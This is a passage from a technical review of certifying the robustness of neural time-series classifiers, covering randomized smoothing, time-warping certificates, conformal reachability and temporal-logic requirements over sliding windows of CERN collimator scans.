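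The tests used image networks, and the bounds apply to one operation at a time, which loses much of the precision for per-window normalisation. In the three-reading example, bounding the squares, the root and the division separately gave a lower bound of −1.71 for a value that never falls below −1.37. Closing that gap requires a bound for the whole formula that uses the fact that the same readings appear in the numerator and the denominator.

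## Statistical certificates, including for time-warped signals

The verifiers described so far use the network's weights, so each new operation needs its own bounds and each unstable ReLU adds computation. Statistical methods instead treat the network as a black box, running it on many randomly perturbed signals and drawing conclusions from the outputs, so they work for any architecture and preprocessing. The conclusions hold with high probability rather than certainty, and they may not apply to the original network or to every signal in the input set.

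### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns an existing classifier f into a new one, g. To classify a window x, g adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading and runs f on the result. It repeats this many times and returns the class that f chose most often. With unlimited votes,

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + η) = c)

where η is the noise.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculated how far a signal can move before the winner can change. Suppose f returns the winning class with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B. Then g returns the same class for every signal closer to x than

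r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2, because a normally distributed value is less than two standard deviations above its mean 97.7% of the time. If all the remaining votes go to one other class, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

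The proof looks for the classifier f that would lose votes fastest when x moves by a disturbance d. The noisy copies of x form a cloud, and the copies of x + d form the same cloud, shifted by d. The worst f assigns the winning class only to the part of the first cloud that lies farthest back from the direction of d. This part ends at a flat boundary at right angles to d, at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the cloud by d brings its centre closer to the boundary, and the winner's share of the vote falls to

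Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖d‖/σ)

This share stays above one half as long as ‖d‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). Every other f with the same vote at x has at least as large a share, so the result holds for any network. Cohen and colleagues also show that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates a lower bound from a finite number of votes. If all n votes agree, the bound at confidence 1 − α is α^(1/n), because a class with a lower probability would win all n votes with probability less than α. With 10,000 unanimous votes and α = 0.001, p_A is at least 0.99931 and the radius is 3.2σ, or 0.008 for σ = 0.0025. If only 9,900 votes agree, the bound drops to about 0.9865 and the radius to 2.2σ.

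Extra votes increase the radius very slowly. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes 24 million. In practice, a larger radius requires more noise, which makes the signal harder to classify. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 with a classifier that was 67% accurate. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, and accuracy fell to 44%.

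Long windows make a Euclidean radius less useful against noise that affects every reading. The main CERN experiments allow each reading to move by 0.12 standard deviations. If all 1,260 readings move that far, the Euclidean distance is 0.12 × √1260, or about 4.3. Certifying that radius with 10,000 votes would require a σ of at least 1.3 standard deviations, so the added noise would be larger than the signal's variation. The same radius is more useful against a glitch that affects only a few readings.

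### A guarantee for the smoothed classifier

The certificate applies to the voting classifier g, and the network f may still be fragile. Suppose f misclassifies a small region of signals near x that contains 0.1% of the noisy copies. Anyone who can place a signal in that region fools f every time, but the region barely affects g's vote. To benefit from the certificate, a device has to run the vote for each decision. This multiplies its computation, and f may need retraining on noisy signals.

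With α = 0.001, up to one in 1,000 windows can receive a false certificate on average. In deployment, the vote also uses a finite number of noisy copies, so it can occasionally return the wrong winner when two classes are close. But the certificate covers every signal within the radius, including one chosen by an attacker who knows the network. The random noise is used only to estimate the vote at x, and the theorem extends the guarantee from x to the other signals.

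Smoothing also works with the CERN classifier's per-window normalisation. If the noise is added to the raw signal, the normalisation is part of f and needs no bound.

### Classifiers for time series

The radius depends on how consistently f predicts the same class under noise, so averaging several networks can increase it. Suppose there are two classes and, under noise, the winning margin is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The margin is then positive 84% of the time, which gives a radius of σ. Halving the margin's standard deviation raises this to 97.7% and doubles the radius. However, training several networks takes a lot of computation.

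Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) got a similar effect from a single network in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*. During training, they add noise and set a random tenth of the readings to zero. To classify a signal, they apply five fixed masks of this kind to each noisy copy and average the network's five sets of scores to get that copy's vote. They say the guarantee requires fixed masks, although Cohen and colleagues' theorem also covers randomized classifiers.

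They tested three architectures on six public datasets, with 1,000 noisy copies per signal. These are the results for InceptionTime, a CNN, at σ = 0.4. Each cell gives the average certified radius, then the accuracy.

| Dataset | One network | Five networks | One network, five masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | 0.243 / 59.5% | 0.361 / 61.7% | 0.532 / 58.5% |
| CricketX | 0.814 / 83.1% | 0.862 / 84.6% | 0.862 / 84.4% |
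| CBF | 0.979 / 100% | 0.981 / 100% | 0.978 / 99.9% |
| SyntheticControl | 0.902 / 99.7% | 0.912 / 99.7% | 0.808 / 84.0% |

Masking more than doubled the radius on the first dataset and matched five networks on the second, in about a fifth of their training time. It hurt results on SyntheticControl, whose signals have only 60 steps. It usually lowered the accuracy of LSTM-FCN, which has recurrent layers, and Dong and colleagues advise against using masking with such networks.

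The average radius can be misleading because a method may raise it by misclassifying difficult signals. Misclassified signals usually count as zero, but these averages are too high for that convention to have been used. With σ = 1.6, every architecture reached an average radius of about 3 or more on ChlorineConcentration, at an accuracy of 54% to 55%. The networks probably returned the most common class for almost every signal, which gives a large radius but makes them useless as classifiers.

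An attack gave more direct evidence. On ChlorineConcentration, disturbances of length 0.25 fooled the ordinary network 98% of the time, the smoothed network 55% and the masked version 24%. Masking did not help on CricketX, where disturbances of length 1 fooled the plain smoothed network 32% of the time and the masked ones 33% or 39%, depending on the type of mask.

In *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, Belkhouja and Doppa (2022) argued that Euclidean distance is the wrong measure for signals. In some of their datasets, signals from different classes are closer together than an ordinary attack would move them. Their framework, TSA-STAT, instead limits how much a disturbance can change statistics such as each channel's mean and standard deviation.

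One statistical certificate covers shifts in a signal's mean. The method runs the classifier on copies of the signal with zero-mean noise and on copies whose noise has a constant offset. If the same class wins the vote in both sets, a formula based on the difference between the two noise distributions gives a permitted shift in the mean, δ. The method was tested with 1D CNNs on nine datasets. On WISDM, which contains six human activities in windows of three channels and 200 steps, certified accuracy was 83% at δ = 0 and about 28% at δ = 1.

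Belkhouja and Doppa's derivation compares noise distributions that differ by a constant offset, so it can support a guarantee only for constant offsets, and only for the smoothed classifier. They describe the guarantee as covering any signal whose channel means are within δ of the original's, which cannot be right for a useful classifier. If one shifted a recording of somebody sitting to have the same means as a recording of somebody walking, the classifier would have to give both the same label. Their algorithm also treats the observed vote shares as exact and gives no confidence level. Even if all 1,000 votes agree, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the true share is at least 99.3%.

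A constant offset is a realistic fault, but star sets already handle it well, with one free variable per channel.

### Measuring distance with time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) measures the distance between two signals after stretching and compressing them in time to match as well as possible. Let D(i, j) be the lowest cost of matching the first i readings of x with the first j readings of x′. Then

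D(i, j) = (x(i) − x′(j))² + min{ D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1) }

with D(1, 1) = (x(1) − x′(1))², ignoring terms outside the table. For two signals of length T, the DTW distance is √D(T, T).

Take x = 0, 2, 0, 0 and x′ = 0, 0, 3, 0. The peak in x′ comes one step later and is one unit higher. The table shows D, with the readings of x down the side and those of x′ along the top.

| | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
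|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| **2** | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **0** | 4 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| **0** | 4 | 4 | 13 | 1 |

The last entry is 1, so the DTW distance is 1, which comes entirely from the difference in height. The Euclidean distance is √13, or about 3.6, mostly because of the delay. In practice, users limit the warping so that a reading can match only readings at most w steps away.

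*Fortifying Time Series* derives a certificate in this distance for anomaly detectors. A detector returns a score and raises an alarm above a threshold, so there are no votes to count. The method instead takes the median score over 1,000 noisy copies of the window. If a signal moves by a Euclidean distance r, its new median must lie between two percentiles of the scores at the original signal:

Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ)

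For r = σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the 84th percentile is below the threshold, no signal within a distance of σ can raise a false alarm. The same mathematics would work for a regression network. If the 84th percentile of its RUL estimates under noise is 124 cycles, no signal within σ can push the median estimate above 124. The percentiles are estimated from samples, so they need a margin for error.

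The remaining step converts the Euclidean guarantee into one about DTW. It uses a band around the recorded signal. At each time step, the band runs from the signal's lowest to its highest reading within w steps. Warping can match a reading of x′ only with readings in the band, so the DTW distance is at least the Euclidean distance from x′ to the band, which is called the Keogh lower bound.

Let Δ(t) be the distance from x(t) to the farther edge of the band, and let B = √(Σ Δ(t)²). A signal inside the band is at most B away from x. If r is larger than B, a signal more than r away from x must leave the band by at least r − B. So every signal with a DTW distance below r − B is within Euclidean distance r of x, where the original guarantee applies. If r is at most B, this argument gives no guarantee for DTW distance.

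*Fortifying Time Series* gives a larger radius:

√(M² + r² − B²) − M, where M is the largest Δ(t)

The formula assumes that the worst signal leaves the band at a single time step. A signal that leaves it slightly at every step, in proportion to Δ(t), can get equally far from x while staying closer to the band. With 50 steps, Δ(t) = 0.1 throughout and r = 1, the published formula gives 0.61, but the argument above supports only 0.29. Unless the correct value happens to equal the published one, the published radii are larger than the proof supports.

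The DTW certificate covers only part of the region inside the Euclidean radius, so the conversion adds no new signals to the guarantee. It is also seriously limited for signals with sharp features. For a flat signal with one spike of height 10 and w = 1, Δ(t) is 10 at three time steps, so B is 17.3. With σ = 0.5 and 1,000 copies, r cannot exceed about 1.23, which is far below B. The method therefore certifies nothing for this signal, even though a late spike is a standard reason for using DTW.

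The experiments covered three neural detectors on eight datasets, with windows of 50 steps, w = 4 and σ = 0.5. Average radii ranged from 0.011 to 0.351, and the share of windows with any certificate ranged from 11% to almost 100%. Some of the largest individual radii, up to 2.35, exceed the limit of 1.23 under the stated settings. Longer windows and more warping reduced the certified share, as expected from B. For one detector on server data, the share fell from 83% with 50 steps and w = 2 to 33% with 200 steps and w = 10.

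Here too, a detector can have certificates for a high share of windows and still be useless. On credit-card data, the detector COUTA had certificates for 99.9% of windows, but its F1-score, which combines missed anomalies and false alarms, fell from 0.192 to 0.003.

Under an attack with a DTW budget of 1, the smoothed version of COUTA did much better than the original on the four datasets tested. On one of them, its F1-score was 0.948, compared with 0.084 without a defence and 0.761 with ordinary Euclidean smoothing. These gains were measured in experiments and are not certified, because the attack budget exceeds the average certified radius. Converting a radius from one distance to another does not change the detector's output, so the improvement over ordinary smoothing must come from other differences, such as the use of the median.

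### Where the noise enters an audio network

In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) examined how preprocessing changes the meaning of a certificate. Their CNN has four convolutional blocks and reads a Mel spectrogram computed from the waveform. They tested it on Speech Commands (one-second recordings of spoken keywords) and ESC-50 (five-second environmental sounds).

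Positive-radius certified accuracy is the share of recordings that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius above zero. The tests added noise to the waveform and certified each recording from 10,000 noisy copies at 99.9% confidence. As the noise level σ rose from 0.0025 to 0.02, this accuracy stayed between 92.1% and 92.7% on the keywords and fell from 68.7% to 65.5% on environmental sounds.

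The median radius at σ = 0.0025 was 0.007996 on both datasets. This is the maximum that 10,000 votes allow, so the vote was unanimous for at least half of the recordings, and the median doesn't show how much more noise they could tolerate. Park and colleagues note that the same radius is smaller relative to an environmental recording, at 91 decibels below the signal compared with 84 for the other dataset. They attribute the gap to different waveform energies. Judging by the reported numbers, both sets have the same average loudness, so the gap comes entirely from the length of the recordings. Five seconds of sound have five times as many samples as one second, and the radius applies to all of them together.

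Adding the noise to the spectrogram instead of the waveform raised certified accuracy on environmental sounds from 65.5% to 68.4% at σ = 0.02, but the two figures are not comparable because a change of 0.02 in a waveform sample and a change of 0.02 in the logarithm of a band's energy have no common scale. The spectrogram certificate does not establish how much microphone noise the network tolerates, and it covers spectrograms that no sound produces. A guarantee about sound requires adding the noise to the waveform or using the guaranteed bounds on spectrograms from the previous section.

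A third option is to add noise to the waveform and then process it before classification. At σ = 0.0025, clipping every noisy sample to between −1 and 1 reduced certified accuracy from 92.25% to 80.05% on the keywords and from 68.7% to 53.7% on environmental sounds. The theorem still holds for the same set of waveforms, but it now applies to a classifier that includes the clipping. Park and colleagues explain this correctly in their analysis but later describe clipping as changing the set of disturbances.

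Most of that loss probably comes from clipping rather than noise. The recordings have a root-mean-square amplitude of about 1, so their peaks are well above 1, and clipping cuts off much of the speech. According to Park and colleagues, clipping changed the keyword recordings 272 times as much as the noise did, a change about two-thirds the size of the recordings themselves. If a product clips its input, the certificate should include the clipping, but a lower input gain might avoid most of the loss.

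### Conformal reachability

Smoothing changes the classifier. Conformal reachability leaves the network alone and estimates which outputs it produces, by the following steps:

1. Choose a probability distribution over the input set, such as independent uniform noise on every reading.
2. Draw a calibration sample of m signals from it and run the network on each.
3. Score each output by its distance from a reference output fixed in advance.
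4. Use one of the highest scores as a threshold. The probabilistic reachable set contains all outputs that score no more than this.

For one RUL estimate, this set is simply an interval. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, give the guarantee at two levels. If the threshold is the ℓ-th smallest of the m scores, then

P( coverage > 1 − ε ) > 1 − F(1 − ε)

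Coverage is the probability that the output for a new signal from the same distribution lies in the set. F is the cumulative distribution function of a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ, and ε is the share of signals whose outputs may fall outside the set.

NNV3 includes this method as an alternative to its sound analysis. Tumlin and colleagues used 9,230 calibration signals to get 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence, which corresponds to setting the threshold at the second-highest score. If the threshold were too low for 99.9% coverage, more than one in 1,000 signals would score above it. One would then expect at least nine such signals in the sample, and the chance of drawing at most one is about 0.1%.

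For a network with many outputs, computing a separate interval for each gives a very loose set. The method can instead build a simpler surrogate whose reachable set it can compute. It then uses the conformal step to bound the difference between the surrogate and the real network, and enlarges the surrogate's set by that bound. The surrogate can be a small ReLU network, which a star-set verifier can handle. Hashemi and colleagues found that this kind of surrogate failed when many pixels could change, so they replaced it with a step that moves each output of the real network to the nearest point in a region spanned by sampled outputs.

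The computation time depends mainly on how long the network takes to run. Hashemi and colleagues analysed image-segmentation networks with 5 to 66 million parameters in 3.5 to 18 minutes on average. Tumlin and colleagues tested three of the 72 properties of TinyYOLO, an object detector, and each took about two minutes. Neither team tested conformal reachability on time series, but the method needs no changes for a 1D CNN.

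A statistical certificate depends on the distribution from which the calibration signals are sampled. Suppose a network averages 630 readings, each of which can be wrong by up to δ, and the errors in the calibration signals are independent and uniform. The errors mostly cancel, so 99.9% of the sampled averages move by less than 8% of δ. A sensor with a constant offset of δ shifts the average by the full δ, about 13 times as far. This offset is in the input set, but random sampling will practically never produce anything like it. An attacker would choose this kind of disturbance, and an ordinary sensor calibration fault can cause it.

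It would help to sample offsets, drifts and glitches as well as independent noise, but an engineer has to anticipate them. Rare signals remain a problem even when the sampling distribution is right. At 99.9% coverage, a network that reads one window per second could produce an output outside the set about 86 times a day. Such an output does not necessarily violate the property, but the guarantee does not rule out a violation.

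NNV3 gives the same verdict whether it has proved a property or shown only that it holds with this coverage and confidence. Tumlin and colleagues explain that the probabilistic set may omit real outputs, so anyone reporting a result needs to state which mode produced it. Conformal analysis still offers more than the sampling-based verdicts of a tool such as SobolBox, because it quantifies the chance of being wrong for a stated distribution.

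### Choosing between the methods

| | Star sets and linear bounds | Randomized smoothing | Conformal reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network covered | Original | Smoothed version | Original |
| Signals covered | All in the stated set | All within a Euclidean distance | A share, such as 99.9%, of those drawn from a chosen distribution |
| Strength | Proof | High confidence for each window | High confidence in the share |
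| Computation | Grows with uncertain readings and unstable ReLUs | 1,000 to 10,000 votes per certificate in the time-series and audio studies, plus a vote for every decision in service | About 900 to 9,200 calibration runs in these studies, plus any surrogate |
| Scale | 36 to 92 seconds per window for a small battery CNN with 150 noisy readings | ImageNet classifiers in 2019 | 66 million parameters in 3.5 minutes |

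For a small CNN with few uncertain readings, as in the Collins benchmark, a deterministic proof is stronger and takes little computation, so there is little reason to accept a statistical guarantee instead. The choice is harder for a large audio network or a long window in which every reading is noisy. If an attacker could influence the signal, smoothing gives the more relevant guarantee, provided the device can run the network as many times as the vote requires and the certified radius is large enough to be useful. Conformal analysis suits ordinary sensor noise that engineers have measured and can reproduce.

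## Verifying decisions made over many overlapping windows

A certificate for one window is of limited use to a CERN operator, because operators decide on a whole scan. During a scan, a motor turns the crystal through a range of angles while the two monitors record one long signal. The classifier takes the first W time steps as input, then the window shifts by one step and the process repeats until the end of the signal. Each window gives a probability for each of the three classes, so a scan gives three curves. According to Fink and colleagues, operators look for the stretch where the channeling curve is high, and a numerical routine then finds the best angle within it.

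One odd value in a noisy curve means little, so operators act on patterns. A false peak can stop the scan at a poor angle, which makes the collimator less effective. If a peak is missed, operators have to repeat the scan, which uses up scarce beam time.

Neighbouring windows share all but one of their time steps, so a reading in the middle of a long scan appears in W consecutive windows. With the longest CERN window, one bad reading can influence 630 scores.

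### What separate proofs miss

If a verifier proves that the class cannot change in any window of a scan, then no decision based on the sequence of classes can change either. If it proves this for only some windows, the effect on the decision depends on where the others are, which the success rate does not show. For example, if the verifier proves 80 of 100 windows robust, the other 20 might be scattered along the scan, where an operator would ignore a brief change of class, or they might form one block that covers the peak.

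Separate proofs can also be too pessimistic. Take the signal 2, 1, 0 and a classifier that reads two time steps and returns the first minus the second. Only the middle reading is uncertain, by an amount a of up to 0.5 either way. The two windows give the scores

2 − (1 + a) = 1 − a and (1 + a) − 0 = 1 + a

A requirement that at least one score reaches 1 always holds here, because the first score is at least 1 when a ≤ 0 and the second is at least 1 when a ≥ 0. But a verifier that bounds each window separately gets a range of 0.5 to 1.5 for both scores. Those ranges allow both scores to be 0.5, so the verifier reports a violation. No signal can cause it, because the first score is 0.5 only if a = 0.5 and the second only if a = −0.5.

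Fink and colleagues call disturbances of neighbouring windows consistent if they agree on every shared reading. The simplest way to guarantee this is to disturb the whole signal once and cut the windows from the result. This also reduces the number of variables. Their noise model has three variables per time step, so 16 neighbouring windows of 630 steps would need 30,240 variables if each window had its own copy. Together the windows cover only 645 steps, so disturbing the signal once needs 1,935.

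A requirement on a whole scan also needs one fixed noise limit for each reading. In the single-window experiments, the limit for a reading was a fraction of its window's standard deviation, which changes as the window moves. The same error in the same reading could then be allowed in one window and forbidden in the next.

### Writing the pattern down

Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on how values change over time. Its basic statements, such as "the score is at least 0.9", compare a value with a threshold at one moment. More complex statements use "and", "or" and "not", along with three operators that apply over a time interval. "Always" requires a condition to hold throughout the interval, "eventually" requires it to hold at least once, and "until" requires one condition to hold until another does.

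Each formula also has a numerical measure ρ of how well a signal satisfies it. The STL literature calls this measure "robustness", but it describes one fixed signal, unlike local robustness. For a sequence of scores s(0), s(1) and so on, the rules are:

| Formula | Measure at window i |
|---|---|
| Score at least c | s(i) − c |
| Not φ | −ρ(φ, i) |
| φ and ψ | The smaller of ρ(φ, i) and ρ(ψ, i) |
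| φ or ψ | The larger of ρ(φ, i) and ρ(ψ, i) |
| Always[a, b] φ | The smallest ρ(φ, j) for j from i + a to i + b |
| Eventually[a, b] φ | The largest ρ(φ, j) for j from i + a to i + b |

The signal satisfies the formula if the value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. Conventions differ for zero; here, a value of zero also means the signal satisfies the formula.

Take the scores 0.2, 0.95, 0.97, 0.93 and 0.4, and the requirement that the score stay at 0.9 or above for three windows in a row:

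eventually[0, 2] always[0, 2] (score ≥ 0.9)

Subtracting 0.9 gives −0.7, 0.05, 0.07, 0.03 and −0.5. The smallest value in each run of three is −0.7, 0.03 and −0.5, and the largest of these is 0.03. The scores therefore satisfy the requirement with a margin of 0.03, so they would still satisfy it if each score changed by up to 0.03.

Nested time limits add up to the formula's horizon, the number of further scores needed to evaluate it. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) give the general rule in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*. For example, evaluating "eventually[0, 60] always[0, 4]" needs scores from 64 further windows. With windows of 630 steps, a proof of this formula has to cover 694 steps of signal.

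This language can express both CERN errors. Let m(i) be the channeling score of window i minus the higher of the other two scores, so m is positive when the classifier picks channeling. To rule out a missed peak, one could require that m stay at zero or above for five windows in a row somewhere in the true alignment region. To rule out a false peak, one could require that every run of five windows outside this region contain at least one with a negative m. Five is only an illustration, and the right number depends on how long a false peak has to be before an operator believes it.

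Basic STL cannot directly compare scores from different times, so it cannot directly express the requirement that the highest channeling score lies in the true region. That requirement can instead be computed outside the logic by adding a few maximum operations after the classifier.

### Checking a formula on ranges of scores

For each window, a verifier has a range that contains every score the permitted disturbances can produce, rather than an exact score. *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) extends STL to such ranges. The smaller of two uncertain values lies between the smaller of their lower limits and the smaller of their upper limits. Likewise, the larger value lies between the larger of their lower limits and the larger of their upper limits. For a formula without "not" in which every threshold is a minimum, this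 amounts to evaluating the formula twice, once on all the lower limits and once on all the upper limits.

The result is a range for ρ, which gives one of three verdicts. If the whole range is at or above zero, the formula is true for every permitted signal. If the whole range is below zero, it is false for all of them. Otherwise the verdict is undefined. The later method *pacSTL* (2025), which obtains probabilistic bounds from data, also treats a range that spans zero as undecided.

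If each score in the five-score example can move by 0.02, the range for ρ is 0.01 to 0.05, which proves that the requirement holds. If each score can move by 0.05, the range is −0.02 to 0.08 and the verdict is undefined.

This check takes very little computation. When Baird and colleagues used it to monitor the recorded flight of a miniature blimp, each time step took 0.0073 seconds with uncertain positions and speeds, compared with 0.0035 seconds without uncertainty. In a simulated control problem, they computed the exact range of ρ with a mixed-integer program, which took about ten times as long. The quick check gave the same range at 107 of 119 time steps. That system had only two state variables and very small disturbances, so the result is weak evidence about classifier windows that share nearly all their readings.

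Baird and colleagues also proved that the range of ρ is as tight as the ranges of the scores allow, provided the formula has no "not" and its statements only become truer as the values rise. Any remaining slack comes from loose bounds on the network or from treating the scores as independent. In the 2, 1, 0 example, ρ gets a range of −0.5 to 0.5 when its true range is 0 to 0.5. The bounds on each score are exact, so all of the slack comes from treating the scores as independent when the windows share a reading.

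An "always" requirement can be verified one window at a time, ignoring the readings that windows share, without weakening the proof. This is because every score stays above a threshold for all disturbances exactly when each window meets that requirement for all disturbances. Separate proofs lose precision with "eventually" and "or", because one disturbance may make the first window fail and a different one the second, while no single disturbance makes both fail. Both CERN requirements contain an "eventually" of this kind. The one about false peaks requires at least one window in every five to resist the disturbance, and separate bounds may allow each of the five to fail even though no single disturbance makes them all fail.

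### Refining an undecided result

A workshop on formal requirements engineering and AI accepted a paper on this problem by Fink, Fernandez Adiego and Katoen, *Verifying STL Properties of Sliding-Window Neural Classifiers under Adversarial Perturbations*, according to RWTH Aachen's *Paper at RExAI 2026*.

In general, a verifier can deal with an undecided result in a loop of four steps:

1. Bound the scores of each window over all permitted disturbances, with any sound verifier.
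2. Evaluate the formula on these ranges. If the result is true, the requirement is proved.
3. If not, search for one disturbance of the whole signal that breaks the formula when the real classifier processes every window. If the search finds one, the requirement is violated.
4. If it finds none, refine the description and return to the first step. The verifier can split the set of disturbances or restore a dependency between windows that the separate bounds left out.

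This approach is called abstraction refinement. CNN-Abs applies it within a single network by restoring connections it had cut.

In the example, the second step gives a range of −0.5 to 0.5, so it is undecided. The search in the third step finds no violation of the requirement. For instance, a = 0.5 gives scores of 0.5 and 1.5, which meet it.

Splitting the range of a at zero is enough to verify the requirement. For a between −0.5 and 0, the first score lies between 1 and 1.5, and for a between 0 and 0.5, the second does. The cut must be exactly at zero, because both scores equal 1 there and the requirement holds with no margin. If the threshold were 0.9, any cut between −0.1 and 0.1 would work. On real networks, the right place to cut is unknown, and splitting every reading of a long scan would produce far too many pieces.

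Restoring the dependency needs no cut. The two scores always add up to 2, so they cannot both be below 1. For real networks, Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, give a general form of this argument. They ask whether one shared disturbance, such as a fault in a camera, can make a network misclassify several images at once. For each image, a verifier computes a linear lower bound on the margin of the correct class. A linear program then looks for the shared disturbance that makes the largest of these bounds as small as possible. If the result is zero or more, no shared disturbance defeats all the images. For the two windows here, the program is

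minimise t, subject to 1 − a ≤ t, 1 + a ≤ t and −0.5 ≤ a ≤ 0.5

Adding the first two constraints gives 2 ≤ 2t, so t is at least 1, as required. Banerjee and Singh prove that this program loses no precision beyond what the linear bounds have already lost. Their method also tunes the slopes of the ReLU bounds for all the runs together, because the best slope for one run may be poor for the combination. They tested it on groups of separate inputs rather than overlapping windows. The algebra also works for overlapping windows if each window's bound is a function of the shared scan's readings, and with five windows it fits the requirement about false peaks directly.

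The loop is sound because every real score lies within the range computed for its window, and every operator in the formula takes ranges that contain the real values and produces a range that contains the real result. A true verdict on the ranges therefore holds for every permitted signal. Splitting keeps the loop sound as long as the pieces together cover the whole set, and restoring a dependency keeps it sound because every real signal satisfies the added constraint. A "violated" verdict is safe because it comes with a disturbed signal that anyone can check by running it through the classifier. The loop is not guaranteed to end, and it can run out of time before deciding the requirement.

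### One network for the whole scan

A verifier can avoid the separate ranges altogether by turning the formula into part of the network. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues did this for control systems. STL's measure needs only minima and maxima. A ReLU can compute a maximum, as in the rewriting of max pooling, and a minimum in the same way:

min(x, y) = y − ReLU(y − x)

A tournament among 64 scores takes six rounds of comparisons. The combined network outputs ρ, so the whole requirement becomes an ordinary question about the range of one number.

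In the example, the larger score is 1 + a + ReLU(−2a). A star set with the triangle relaxation of this ReLU gives the exact range, 1 to 1.5. Linear bounds reach the lower limit of 1 only if the ReLU's lower line has a slope of ½. DeepPoly uses a slope of 0 or 1, and either one gives a lower bound of 0.5, which is no better than treating the windows separately.

Larger problems show the usual trade-off between precision and time. In one test by Hashemi and colleagues, a controller had to reach a target region between steps 75 and 100 while avoiding two other regions. The two networks in the control loop had at most 50 units per layer. Exact star sets took 1,167 seconds and bounded ρ between 0.0150 and 0.0161, which proves that the controller meets the requirement. Approximate star sets took only 35 seconds, but their bounds of −0.0319 and 0.0256 don't settle whether it does.

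A scan at CERN is a much larger problem. As Banerjee and Singh point out, an exact encoding of several runs may need a separate switch for every ReLU in every run. For 16 CERN windows, that is up to 4.2 million switches. A CNN without padding or per-window normalisation could avoid most of them, because it computes the same hidden values wherever windows overlap, so a verifier needs to treat each value only once. With the CERN layer sizes, about 268,000 values would remain. But the deployed classifier normalises each window separately, so all the hidden values differ slightly from one window to the next.

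General tools can also compare several runs of a network. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) does this with branch and bound, and its main example is a network's stability for any pair of nearby inputs. To exploit the overlap between sliding windows, such a tool would have to match units one position apart, because each shared reading sits one step earlier in the next window.

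### Adversarial sequences in a CERN scan

The evidence from CERN comes from an attack, not a proof. Fink and colleagues define an adversarial sequence as a run of consecutive windows that are all misclassified under consistent disturbances. They call a run of only one window spurious, since an operator would probably disregard it. They call a sequence smooth if the sum of the absolute changes in the three class probabilities from one window to the next stays within a small limit κ. Smooth sequences are more dangerous, because probabilities that jump up and down already look suspicious.

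Fink and colleagues expected such sequences to form around ordinary counterexamples. Moving the window by one step adds only one new reading, so if the disturbance covers the part of the signal that most influences the score, the next window should usually fail too. An exception would be a disturbance that works only at one exact position in the window.

The test used one recorded scan that contained all three classes. The attack optimised a single disturbance of the signal to lower the channeling score in windows 190 to 205, within the same noise limits as the main single-window experiments. It flipped the predictions there from "channeling" to "partial well" and left the rest of the scan essentially unchanged. The curves changed smoothly, although the attack did not require smoothness.

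Such a disturbance is a counterexample to a requirement that channeling win in this region. It also shows that bounding each window separately is not always too pessimistic, since one consistent disturbance made a whole run of windows fail. However, Fink and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept and judge it by eye. One scan cannot show how often such sequences occur, how long they can get or whether adversarial training would prevent them.

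The disturbance also acted like a scaling of the probability curves. If the channeling curve gets lower but keeps its shape, an operator who looks for its highest point might still find the right angle, while a program that waits for "channeling" to become the top class would miss it. The network can therefore violate one formal requirement and satisfy another under the same disturbance, so the requirement being verified needs to match how people or programs use the curve.

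### Proving that a sequence ends

An adversarial sequence is maximal if no other window can extend it while the shared readings stay fixed. If the attack fails to extend a sequence, the sequence is not necessarily maximal, because the attack may be too weak.

A proof that the sequence cannot be extended starts from its last misclassified window. That window fixes all but one time step of the next, including the errors already in those steps. The sequence can continue exactly when some permitted error at the new time step gives the next window a different class from its undisturbed version. Proving that no such error exists is again a local robustness problem, centred on a disturbed signal.

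Deciding whether a sequence can be extended by one time step is a small verification problem, because only the three variables of the new time step are free in the CERN noise model. Fink and colleagues cite the NP-completeness of robustness verification to explain why they settle for sequences that a given attack cannot extend. Their argument shows that a robustness verifier can decide whether an extension exists, but it does not show that this question is as hard as the general problem, and the known hardness proofs need many free inputs. The larger obstacle is probably the per-window normalisation, which still needs sound bounds.

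Sometimes a short calculation shows that the error must continue into the next window. If the wrong class leads by a margin of 2, and sliding the window forward by one reading can change that margin by at most 1.5 for any permitted reading, the next window is also misclassified. Such bounds tend to be loose for deep networks, so the calculation works only when the wrong class leads by a large margin.

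Even a proof that a sequence is maximal establishes little about the scan, because it covers only one disturbance. Different errors in the earlier readings might have produced a longer run. To prove that no disturbance can cause six wrong windows in a row, the verifier has to let all the readings vary together, which is the full STL problem again.

### Signals that never end

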